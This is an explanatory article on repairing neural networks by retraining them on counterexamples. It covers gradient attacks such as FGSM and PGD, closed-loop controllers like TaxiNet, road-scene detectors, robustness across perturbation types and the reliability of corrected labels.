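# Adversarial training as a repair method for neural networks

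## What it means to repair a neural network

Repairing a neural network means changing a trained network so that it meets a requirement it used to violate, while keeping what it already did well. A common way to do this is to collect inputs on which the network fails, label each with the correct output, and retrain the network with these examples added. When the failing inputs come from a deliberate search, this is called adversarial training. Researchers have applied it to image classifiers and to networks that help steer aircraft.

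### Networks, training and control

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The weights and added constants are the network's parameters, written together as $\theta$, and $\mathrm{net}_\theta(x)$ is the output for input $x$. Networks vary widely in size. The ACAS Xu networks, which issue turn advisories to keep aircraft from colliding, have 300 neurons (units that each compute one such sum), while the image classifier VGG-16 has 138 million parameters. Both are test cases in an annual contest for programs that try to prove facts about networks. *The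 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the contest's latest results.

Training sets the network's parameters. It needs examples, each pairing an input with the right output, and a loss, which is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. The training program works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times.

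That procedure does not limit what the network does on inputs outside the collection. Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, give an example. They trained a network with three neurons in its middle layer to predict the position of an industrial robot arm's hand along one axis from six joint angles. In all 141 training examples, the hand lay between -0.35 m and 0.35 m. The typical error on unseen examples was about 2.4 cm, which they considered very satisfactory for such a network. Yet for some joint angles, the network predicted a position more than 0.55 m from zero.

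The robot-arm network's output has no effect on its next input. The same is true of a classifier, a network whose output is a category, such as which digit an image shows. A controller's output moves something, and when each action changes the next input in this way, the arrangement is called a closed loop. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) studies an example, TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centreline of a runway. A camera on the right wing takes a picture, a network uses it to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it points, and a hand-written rule turns the two estimates into a steering command. The aircraft then moves, so the next picture is taken from a new place.

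*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), which also analyses TaxiNet, notes that a closed-loop system can reach an error state even when the network's outputs stay within their safe range. Conversely, one bad estimate may do no harm if the next few are good enough to bring the aircraft back.

### Requirements and counterexamples

A requirement, which most papers call a specification, states precisely what is allowed. For a single network it has the form "if the input lies in this set, the output must lie in that one". For the robot arm, the predicted position must lie between -0.35 m and 0.35 m for all joint angles within the working range. For a digit classifier, every image that differs from a given seven by at most a small stated amount per pixel must be classified as a seven. For a controller, the requirement usually concerns the whole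 run, and the inputs are starting states. Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, and the starting states included the aircraft's position and heading, the weather and the time of day.

A counterexample is an input or starting state on which the requirement fails. One example is a set of joint angles for which the network predicts 0.48 m. Another is a starting position about 1,400 m down the runway, close to where a second runway crosses it and hides the markings. From there, TaxiNet steered the aircraft off the runway.

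A falsifier is a program that searches for counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist. The simplest kind tries random starting states, which was enough to find counterexamples for TaxiNet. Fremont and colleagues simulated over 4,000 random starts, some as far as 8 m from the centreline, and required only that the aircraft get within 1.5 m of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2% of runs, and in 9.1% it left the runway. Even if every run had met the requirement, an untested start could still have failed.

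A verifier either finds a counterexample or proves that there is none. For the robot arm, it could show that no joint angles push the prediction past 0.575 m. But verification can take too long. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained specifically so that proofs about them would succeed. A leading verifier, given 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about these classifiers, ran out of time on 2,994, including 14.33% of the questions about the worst network. Closed-loop systems are even harder to verify because they include a flight simulator or something like it. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) presents falsification as the practical alternative for these systems, one that applies more widely but gives weaker guarantees.

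### Margin

A bare pass or fail gives a search very little to work with, because every passing run looks the same. Falsifiers for closed loops therefore use a margin, a signed number for how far a run is from violating the requirement. If $d(t)$ is the aircraft's distance from the centreline at time $t$, the margin for Boeing's requirement is

$$\min_t \,\bigl(1.5 - |d(t)|\bigr) \;=\; 1.5 - \max_t |d(t)| .$$

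A run whose largest deviation is 2.1 m has margin -0.6, and one whose largest deviation is 1.1 m has margin +0.4. Because only the largest deviation counts, an aircraft that deviates by 2.1 m for one second scores the same as one that deviates by 2.1 m throughout the run.

The papers call this number robustness, which can be confusing because for classifiers the word means resistance to altered inputs. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) credits it to Donzé and Maler, who defined it in 2010 for signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about how quantities change over time. In an example from Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, a simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. One choice of throttle gives a peak of 119.6 within that window, so the margin is about +0.4, even though the car passes 120 shortly afterwards.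 Holding full throttle throughout gives 120.2 at the twentieth second, so the margin is about -0.2 and the run is a counterexample. A falsifier can therefore treat the search as minimisation. It varies the throttle and brake, prefers changes that lower the margin, and stops when the margin drops below zero.

### The repair problem

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, state repair as an optimisation problem:

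$$\text{minimise}_{\theta}\; J(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(\mathrm{net}_\theta(x)) \ge 0 \;\text{ for every } x \in \mathcal{X}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the unknown parameters of the repaired network, and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of inputs that the requirement covers. The function $f$ scores a single output, as the margin scores a run, and the score is zero or more exactly when the output is allowed. For the robot arm, we can use $f(y) = 0.35 - |y|$, so a prediction of 0.48 m scores -0.13.

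The performance cost $J(\theta)$ is meant to preserve what the network already did well. It can be the loss on the original training examples or the distance between the new parameters and the old. Without it, a network that outputs zero for all joint angles would count as a successful repair, because it satisfies the robot-arm requirement even though it is useless. Behaviour that was right before the repair and wrong after it is called a regression. $J$ is the only part of the formula that discourages regressions, but it does not prevent them all, because the average loss can be low even when many individual answers have got worse.

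The formula contains a separate constraint for each $x$ in $\mathcal{X}$. In a typical requirement, $\mathcal{X}$ is a box, meaning that each input can be any real number between a lower and an upper limit, so it contains infinitely many points. Computers store numbers with finite precision, but even five 32-bit inputs allow up to $2^{160}$ combinations. Just checking whether one proposed $\theta$ satisfies all the constraints is a full verification problem.

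Retraining on counterexamples gets around this by replacing the infinite set of constraints with a finite list, $f(\mathrm{net}_\theta(x_i)) \ge 0$ for the counterexamples $x_1, \dots, x_N$ found so far. Any solution of the full problem satisfies this list, but a network that satisfies the list may fail on other inputs, so the search has to be repeated after each round, possibly without end. Plain retraining is looser still, because it only adds the counterexamples to the loss, which pushes the network towards the right answers on them without forcing it to reach them.

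Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, classifies the difficulty of a version of the repair problem without $J$, in which the repair may change at most $k$ parameters. The classification rests on the problem's logical form: there *exist* weights such that *for all* inputs the output is allowed. The "for all" part alone is verification, which is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. Roughly, a counterexample is quick to check once found, but no known method is fast in every case at showing that there is none. Repair also requires choosing new weights. If the new weights must come from a finite grid, Wurm places the problem one level higher in the same hierarchy of difficulty. If they can be any real numbers, the problem falls in a different class, because unknown weights multiply one another as the signal passes from layer to layer. These results are upper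 limits on the difficulty. Wurm conjectures that they are exact but does not prove it.

For a controller, the starting state replaces $x$ and the margin of the run replaces $f$. But a run depends on a long series of outputs, and a negative margin means that the run went wrong but doesn't identify which outputs should have been different.

### What repair is not

Robust training from scratch has a similar aim to repair but starts with an untrained network. It trains the network to resist altered inputs from the first step, for instance by minimising the loss on the worst permitted alteration of each example. There is no earlier network whose good behaviour could regress. The distinction is not sharp, however, since both can use the same attack and the same weight updates. Boetius and colleagues count early adversarial training among the repair methods.

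Data augmentation also adds examples, such as shifted copies of the training images, but these are variations that the developer expects to meet in use. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contrasts them with adversarial inputs, which are unlikely to occur naturally and are worth adding because this particular network gets them wrong. The paper's digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of adversarial inputs before adversarial training and 17.9% afterward. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. The difference arises mostly because, in a weighted sum over $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$, while random moves of the same size largely cancel.

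A run-time filter leaves the network unchanged and tries to catch bad inputs before they do damage. *Prophecy* (2025), a tool that extracts rules from the activity of a network's neurons, can flag inputs that an attacker has probably tampered with. A filter suits a classifier that can decline to answer or hand the case to a person, but it is less suitable for a moving aircraft, which needs a steering command whatever the camera shows.

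*PRUNE* (2025) distinguishes retraining from repair methods that alter a few selected weights and from those that attach a small extra network as a patch. It lists the drawbacks of retraining as randomness, expense and the need for training data that the owner may not have. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) adds that retraining does not always correct the intended defect. The advantage of retraining is that it needs only the training program and some new examples.

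### Early history

The robot-arm network of 2010 was also one of the first networks repaired in this sense. Pulina and Tacchella took the word "repair" from earlier work on adaptive agents. Their verifier checked a coarse approximation of the network, and they retrained on points where the approximation broke the limit under test but the network itself did not. These false alarms still turned out to mark places where the network performed poorly. At the first one, the network predicted 0.484 m where a simulator gave 0.17 m. When they added that point to the training data, labelled with the simulator's answer, and retrained, the range they could prove narrowed from ±0.575 m to ±0.4 m. A second point narrowed it to ±0.355 m. Ten attempts at adding one random point instead of the first gave ranges from ±0.47 m to ±0.6 m. They also reported that adding one example sometimes made a previously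 proven limit unprovable.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) arrived at the same idea through work on image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network misclassify it. They found one for every image they tried and called the altered images adversarial examples. They then added a continually refreshed pool of these examples to the training data. Their aim at that point was to improve ordinary accuracy, and a small digit classifier's test error fell to under 1.2%, from 1.6% with standard regularisation alone. They compared the method to hard-negative mining, an older computer vision practice of retraining a model on the examples it gets most wrong.

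Their search was slow. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single gradient calculation per image, which was fast enough to repeat throughout training. They also recognized that the corrected labels came from a rule that copied each original image's label to its altered version, with no person involved. This rule made the method automatic, but it depends on the alteration being too small to change the right answer.

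## The repair loop for classifiers, step by step

Each round of repair involves searching for failures, labelling them and retraining the classifier. When the search only makes small changes to labelled images, each altered image keeps its original label, so the methods differ mainly in how they search and retrain.

### Searching with gradients

Training uses a gradient, a list of numbers giving how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. The same calculation can be done for pixels. An attack holds the parameters fixed and changes the image in a direction that raises the loss. In papers on classifiers, $f_\theta$ is the network (the $\mathrm{net}_\theta$ of the repair problem), $L(f_\theta(x), y)$ is its loss on input $x$ with label $y$, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any one pixel.

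The single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, is

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\bigr).$$

1. Run the network on $x$ and compute the loss against the label $y$.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Add $\epsilon$ to each pixel whose gradient is positive and subtract $\epsilon$ from each pixel whose gradient is negative.

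If the classifier is linear, this method finds exactly the worst permitted image. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. The error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% on images in which each pixel had changed by a quarter of the range from black to white.

In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, so the best direction at $x$ may be a poor one halfway along the step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to attack networks and to train them:

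1. Start from a random image that differs from $x$ by at most $\epsilon$ in every pixel.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, set it back to the nearest limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

With $\Pi$ standing for the resetting in step 3 (the projection), each repetition computes

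$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Bigl(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t), y)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

On CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale and took 7 steps of size 2.

PGD can find adversarial examples but can't prove that none exist. Mądry and colleagues argue, though, that it comes close to the best that any gradient-based attack can do. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. More searching still made the attack slightly stronger. Their digit classifier got 93.2% of images right against 40 steps from one random start, and 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starts.

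### The objective

The same paper writes search and retraining as a single problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\,\max_{\delta \in S}\, L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $\delta$ is the alteration, $S$ is the set of allowed alterations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over labelled examples. The inner maximisation is the search, and the outer minimisation is the training. The formula also includes the labelling rule, since $y$ stays the same whatever $\delta$ is.

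This is looser than the repair problem, because individual examples can still fail when the average worst-case loss is low, and there is no term $J$ to preserve what the old network did well. Ordinary inputs get some protection because $\delta = 0$ is always allowed, so the worst-case loss on an example is at least its ordinary loss. Goodfellow and colleagues added more protection by giving the unaltered images half the weight in the loss.

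A training program optimises the objective one batch of images at a time. It runs PGD on each image against the current parameters, keeps the original labels, computes the loss on the altered images, updates the parameters once, and throws the altered images away. During the update it treats $\delta$ as a constant, although the worst $\delta$ depends on $\theta$. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the function is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network attacked with PGD, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on altered images still fell steadily.

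Papers report the result as two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on ordinary inputs, and robust accuracy is the share on inputs that a stated attack has altered. The CIFAR10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 50.0% against the 7-step attack it trained on and 45.8% against a 20-step attack.

How well the repair works depends on how well the attack used in training searches for adversarial images. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the single-step attack and a large $\epsilon$, the network learned to handle the narrow set of images that this attack produces but had no resistance to PGD. Training with PGD takes much more computation, because seven steps add seven gradient calculations to every update. Wong and Rice (2020) found in *Fast is better than free* that a single step works about as well if it starts from a random point, as PGD does.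 They reached 45% accuracy against PGD on CIFAR10 after six minutes of training. They also describe a failure they call catastrophic overfitting, which may explain why earlier attempts with single steps failed.

### A repair worked by hand

A linear classifier with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. It computes the score $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ and outputs $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. Let the weights be $(2, 1)$ and the bias $b$ be 0. The point $(0.3, 0.1)$ belongs to class $+1$ and scores $0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7$, so the output is correct. The output must stay correct when each coordinate changes by up to 0.3.

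We use $-ys$ as the loss, which is crude but good enough for one step. Its gradient with respect to the input is $(-2, -1)$. Both entries are negative, so the single-step attack subtracts 0.3 from each coordinate and arrives at $(0, -0.2)$, which scores $-0.2$. This point is a counterexample because its score is negative but the label it inherits from the original input is $+1$.

Retraining uses the gradient of the loss at the counterexample, which is $(0, 0.2)$ for the weights and $-1$ for the bias. A step of 0.5 against the gradient gives weights $(2, 0.9)$ and bias 0.5. The counterexample now scores $-0.18 + 0.5 = 0.32$. Both weights are still positive, so $(0, -0.2)$ is still the worst allowed version of the point, and the classifier therefore classifies every allowed version correctly.

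But the repair has caused a regression at $(-0.1, -0.1)$, which belongs to class $-1$. This point scored $-0.3$ before the update, which was right, and scores $-0.2 - 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.21$ after it, which is wrong.

| Weights and bias | $(0.3, 0.1)$, class $+1$ | Its worst allowed change | $(-0.1, -0.1)$, class $-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, 1)$, 0 | 0.7 | $-0.2$ (wrong) | $-0.3$ |
| $(2, 0.9)$, 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.32 | 0.21 (wrong) |
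| $(1, 0)$, 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 | $-0.05$ |

The last row shows that the regression was avoidable. Weights $(1, 0)$ with bias 0.05 classify everything in the table correctly, so the two demands do not conflict. The error came from the update, which raised the bias and so affected the score of every input, including inputs far from the counterexample. A second update on the damaged point does not help. With the same step size, it gives weights $(2.05, 0.95)$ and bias 0, which returns $(-0.1, -0.1)$ to $-0.3$ but also returns the counterexample to $-0.19$, undoing the repair. This is a good reason to mix old and new examples and take many small steps.

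The example works only because the second point has to be classified correctly only in its unaltered form. If it also had to be classified correctly under changes of up to 0.3, no classifier could succeed, because $(0.1, 0)$ is within 0.3 of both points and would need both labels.

### Old failures or fresh ones

The min-max procedure always uses failures of the current network. The alternative is to collect a fixed batch of failures once, label them, and retrain until the network handles them. This leaves time for a slow search and for people to check the labels. Failures reported by users also come as a fixed batch, since nobody can produce new ones on demand.

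The retrained network may be weak elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR10 network correctly classified 86.0% of images that PGD had altered to fool an ordinarily trained copy of it, but only 50.0% when PGD attacked the network itself with the same number of steps. Testing only on the ordinary network's failures would have made the repair look much more successful than it was. Mądry and colleagues also note that PGD reliably defeats networks trained on attacks computed against other, similar networks.

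Szegedy and colleagues used a continually refreshed pool, which falls between these approaches. They altered the outputs of each inner layer as well as the images, and kept a separate pool for each. They saw no improvement in ordinary accuracy without this, but later work has mostly dropped it. Goodfellow and colleagues later got better results from altering only the input in networks whose neurons have no upper limit on their output, because such networks can make their inner values so large that an alteration of fixed size hardly matters.

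The network can be fine-tuned or trained anew. Fine-tuning adjusts the deployed network's parameters in a relatively short run. Training anew starts from random parameters and takes a full training run on the whole dataset plus the failures, and only the data keeps the new network's answers close to the old one's. Fine-tuning is closer to repair as defined earlier, and for very large models it is usually the only affordable option. Its danger is that a few updates aimed at one failure can change everything else, as they did in the hand-worked example.

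*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) covers networks that already resist one attack and must then resist another. Adding a penalty computed on adversarially altered inputs to fine-tuning on the new attack raised accuracy by up to about 7 points when an attacker could use either attack. A penalty based on random noise often made the result worse.

### A road-scene detector

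In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) ran the loop with fixed batches on squeezeDet, a network that draws boxes around cars in road scenes. Their search varied whole scenes rather than pixels. An image generator pasted one to three cars onto a road background and set the brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour, so that 14 numbers described each picture. It had 35 backgrounds and 36 car models. The corrected labels were exact because the generator set each car's position.

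Dreossi and colleagues scored the detector on each image by precision (the share of its boxes that match a car) and recall (the share of cars that it finds). They counted an image as a counterexample if either score was below 0.75. They trained the detector on 1,500 random images and tested it on 750 more, where it averaged 98.5% precision and 98.4% recall.

They then collected 1,500 counterexamples with each of four search methods: random sampling, random sampling with a minimum distance between scenes, a sequence that covers the space evenly, and a search concentrated on promising regions. They added half of each method's counterexamples to the training set and used the other half as a test set. The original network's precision on these test sets ranged from 37.2% to 74.3%.

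Standard data augmentation, which adds cropped, flipped and blurred copies of training images, raised precision by an average of 4.9 points across the counterexample test sets. Adding counterexamples raised it by 14.4 to 16.1 points, depending on the search method. Recall rose by about 14 points for three of the methods and by 6.2 points for the one that concentrated its search, compared with 4.5 points for standard augmentation.

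This is good evidence that retraining on new failures helps more than retraining on altered copies of old images. It is weaker evidence that the new images need to be failures, because the counterexamples were also all new scenes, while standard augmentation added none. The comparison did not include a network retrained on 750 new scenes chosen regardless of whether the detector failed on them.

The experiment then went through several rounds with random search, each time collecting failures of the best network so far. These are the precisions, in per cent:

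| Network | Original test images | Failures of the original | Failures after round 1 | Failures after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5 | 69.6 | | |
| After round 1 | 98.8 | 82.0 | 59.2 | |
| After round 2 | 99.0 | 86.5 | 82.2 | 53.1 |
| After round 3 | 99.7 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 87.9 |

Accuracy on the original test set rose slightly. The lowest figure in each of the last three columns is low partly because those sets contain only images on which that same network failed. The time taken to find failures is a better sign of progress. The first round of search took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and Dreossi and colleagues stopped the fourth after more than 50. If the batches were of similar size, failures in the third round were less than a quarter as common as in the first. However, precision on the first batch of failures fell by almost 3 points in the last round.

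They also kept a table of the features of each failure and looked for patterns. Among 500 counterexamples, 13 showed a white car seen from behind on a forest road, with the other cars facing the camera. Steering the search towards such patterns produced 329 failures in 10,000 tries, compared with 103 for random search. Retraining on 250 of these images gave results comparable to retraining on 750 of the others. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues later built the search, table and retraining into a general toolkit, *VERIFAI* (2019).

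The training images, test images and counterexamples all came from the generator, using the same 35 backgrounds and 36 cars. This was a deliberate choice that made the comparison fair. Dreossi and colleagues left real road images to future work, so the experiment doesn't test whether the detector fails on the same things in real photographs, or whether retraining on pasted cars would help there. However long it runs, the search also can't find failures that depend on something the 14 numbers don't encode, such as a pedestrian in front of the car or rain on the lens. The rising search times therefore show only that failures became rarer among the images the generator can produce.

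### Repairs that do not carry over

The same limit applies to attacks on pixels, since retraining protects against the kind of change that the search explored. The usual kind, an $\ell_\infty$ attack, caps how much each pixel may change. An $\ell_1$ attack caps the sum of all the changes, so it can alter a few pixels heavily. An $\ell_2$ attack caps the square root of the sum of squared changes. Other attacks rotate, shift or warp the image.

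Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a CIFAR10 network against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and got 71.0% robust accuracy on them. When the attacker could choose between $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ for each image, accuracy fell to 16.4%. With a choice between $\ell_\infty$ and small rotations and shifts, it fell to 8.7%. A network trained only on rotations and shifts had no resistance to $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Robustness can partly transfer, though, as a network trained on $\ell_1$ attacks kept 53.4% accuracy against $\ell_\infty$.

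Tramèr and Boneh also prove that in one simple setting no classifier can resist both. Each input has one strong feature, usually $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, and many weak features that are each slightly correlated with the class. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with mean 0.02 in the positive class and independent noise of standard deviation 1. Their sum has mean 200 and standard deviation 100, so its sign alone gives the right class about 98% of the time.

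An $\ell_\infty$ attack that moves every feature by 0.04 turns the average sum from 200 to $-200$ but barely changes the strong feature. An $\ell_1$ attack with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature while shifting the sum by only 2. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the $\ell_\infty$ attack but is vulnerable to the $\ell_1$ attack, and the reverse is true of one that relies on the sum. Mixing the two doesn't help. By the theorem, the error rate averaged over the two attacks is at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh don't claim that this conflict is inevitable for real images, which are messier.

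Training on several attacks at once helps. Training on whichever attack did the most damage to each image raised accuracy to 61.1% against an attacker who could choose either $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$. The best possible accuracy, based on the results of separately trained networks, was 66.2%. The same method reached 65.7% against a choice of $\ell_\infty$ or rotation, but an attacker who combined a smaller rotation with a smaller pixel change reduced this to 56.0%. Each additional attack also increases the computation needed for training.

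Training against one type of attack can make a network less accurate on others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, ran 32 attacks of five types against networks trained on photographs in 100 classes. Training against strong elastic warping improved accuracy on strong warping but lowered it on every other type of attack. They warn that such comparisons depend heavily on the sizes of the attacks, since a poor choice can make one attack look stronger than another.

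Even when two methods make the same kinds of changes to images, retraining on one may not repair the failures found by the other. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, compared gradient attacks with a search that alters images at random and favours those that activate neurons that earlier tests had not activated. Retraining on gradient attacks did not repair the failures from this search, and accuracy on them fell. The result was the same when they restricted the search to brightness, contrast, noise and pixel changes, which excluded the rotations and blurring that gradient attacks cannot perform. Retraining on images from the search did not repair the failures from gradient attacks either.

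Recent work has narrowed the gap but not closed it. *Auto-ART* (2026) covers ten networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Their worst result over several kinds of attack was on average 23.5 points below their $\ell_\infty$ result, and they were consistently weakest against $\ell_1$ attacks. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) describes a network that routes each image to one of several specialised sub-networks. On photographs from 100 classes, 39.65% of its answers withstood all three of the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, compared with 37.52% for the better of two earlier methods. Choosing the right attacks to train on may also help. According to *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), training on one kind of striped pattern improved resistance to many other changes, while training on JPEG compression reduced it.

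### Large vision models

Since 2025, researchers have applied the loop to much larger models, mostly using collected failures rather than pixel attacks. *SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies the rare kinds of image on which a vision model does badly, generates more of them with a text-to-image model, and has a vision-language model (one that answers questions about images in words) discard those that don't fit. The paper reports that retraining reduced errors on the rare cases and introduced no new bugs. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) reviews existing data and actively searches for blind spots to choose what to repair in a model small enough to run on a phone or similar device.

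In *WeVisOne-VL*, Liang, Pan and colleagues at Tencent (2026) made the loop part of routine development for a model that locates objects in images. After each training round, they group the errors, review typical cases, and decide whether the model or the label was wrong. They correct the label if necessary, and the example may then appear more often in the next round. When the model misses an object, they collect more images like it. When it draws a box around something that isn't there, they turn the case into an example whose right answer is "none". They keep a fixed set of images out of training to detect regressions.

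*When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (Qi and Wang, 2026) tests the repair loop on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model. Qi and Wang generated 2.5 million pairs of yes/no questions about photographs. The two questions in each pair differ in one detail and have opposite answers. The model got at least one answer wrong in 22.2% of the pairs. After a check that removed many wrongly labelled cases, they fine-tuned the model on 12,000 failed pairs. To protect its other abilities, they mixed in an equal number of ordinary tasks, mostly labelled with the model's own earlier answers. The training adjusted added parameters amounting to 1% of the model and took about four hours on one graphics card.

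The share of pairs answered correctly rose from 10.0% to 82.8% on failures held back from training, and from 87.4% to 92.4% on pairs drawn without regard to failure. Nearly all of the second gain came from questions about where things are, on which accuracy rose from 66.7% to 96.8%. Accuracy on questions containing a negation fell from 88.7% to 79.7%, even though the model now answered 88.9% of the held-back negation failures correctly. The drop was mostly in negations about objects that are not in the picture. The original model had handled most of these well, so presumably few of them appeared among the failures, and the training data did little to preserve that skill.

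Even the spatial repair was narrower than the averages suggest. Accuracy on questions about which object is above or below another rose from 42.9% to 95.6%. But in a separate test set, the share of photographs for which the model correctly answered yes/no questions about one object being under another fell from 84.5% to 26.4%.

Qi and Wang also ran the comparison that the road-scene experiment lacked, training the same model on checked pairs chosen regardless of whether it had failed on them. Choosing failures instead added 8.5 points on held-out failures but only 0.8 on unselected pairs. The 0.8-point difference comes from a single training run and could well be chance.

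## Where corrected labels come from and when they are wrong

Retraining moves a network's predictions towards the counterexamples' labels. If a label is wrong, the network learns a mistake, and testing won't reveal it if the test images were labelled the same way.

### Sources of labels

The easiest way to label an altered image is to give it the original image's label, which is correct as long as the alteration doesn't change the true class.

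A simulator or image generator can supply exact labels, as in Dreossi and colleagues' road scenes and Pulina and Tacchella's robot arm. These labels stay correct however much the scene changes, as long as the simulator matches the world and the answer is visible in the picture. If a generator pasted one car entirely behind another, the label would still include a box for the hidden car.

Several networks can also label inputs for one another. *DeepXplore* (2017), a testing tool, searches for inputs on which networks built for the same task disagree. The majority answer can serve as the corrected label. Retraining on these inputs improved accuracy by up to 3%.

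A majority vote is less reliable here because the search keeps only inputs on which the networks disagree. Suppose three networks answer a yes/no question, and each is wrong on a random 10% of inputs, independently of the others. The majority is wrong on only 2.8% of all inputs, but it is wrong on 10% of the inputs where the networks disagree, which is the same as a single network's error rate across all inputs. Real networks trained on similar data also tend to share mistakes, which makes the majority even less reliable.

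A requirement doesn't have to specify a single right answer. For the robot arm, retraining can penalise only the part of a prediction that exceeds the 0.35 m limit, $\max(0, |y| - 0.35)$. A prediction of 0.484 m has a penalty of 0.134, which falls to zero once the prediction reaches 0.35 m, even though the simulator's answer for the same joint angles was 0.17 m. Such a penalty can't be wrong if the requirement is right, but it carries much less information than a label, and the rest has to come from the performance cost $J$.

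In some requirements, inputs inherit their label from a nearby example. For instance, a rule may require every image within $\epsilon$ of a given seven to be classified as a seven. These labels are correct only if none of the images has become another digit.

People can also supply the labels, as they usually do for text. If the network controls a system, a slower but more reliable expert controller can supply them.

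### Small changes that alter the class

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, examined when inheritance fails. Let $O(x)$ be the label that people would give an image, and let $x^*$ be an altered version of $x$ within the permitted distance $\epsilon$. A classifier $f_\theta$ that is right about $x$ can then fail in two opposite ways:

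$$\text{too sensitive:}\quad f_\theta(x^*) \neq f_\theta(x) \;\text{ but }\; O(x^*) = O(x)$$

$$\text{too invariant:}\quad f_\theta(x^*) = f_\theta(x) \;\text{ but }\; O(x^*) \neq O(x)$$

The usual adversarial example shows that a classifier is too sensitive to small changes in its input. Adversarial training reduces this sensitivity by teaching the network to give the same answer everywhere within $\epsilon$ of a training image. If that region includes images of another class, the training makes the network too invariant.

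Let $\epsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that turns $x$ into something people would put in another class. If the perturbation limit $\epsilon$ is below $\epsilon^*(x)$, inherited labels are right, but a larger change that people would ignore may still fool the network. If $\epsilon$ is above it, some inherited labels are wrong. No choice of $\epsilon$ avoids both problems, because pixel distance doesn't match people's sense of similarity. Tramèr and colleagues give an example in which replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by the same $\ell_2$ distance as adding noise that people hardly notice. They prove that constructing a distance without this defect is as hard as solving the classification task itself, since anyone who had one could classify an image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

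They tested this on handwritten digits. Their program takes an image, finds the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and makes the original look as much like it as the limit allows. Forty people then classified the altered digits mixed with ordinary ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them gave it the same new label.

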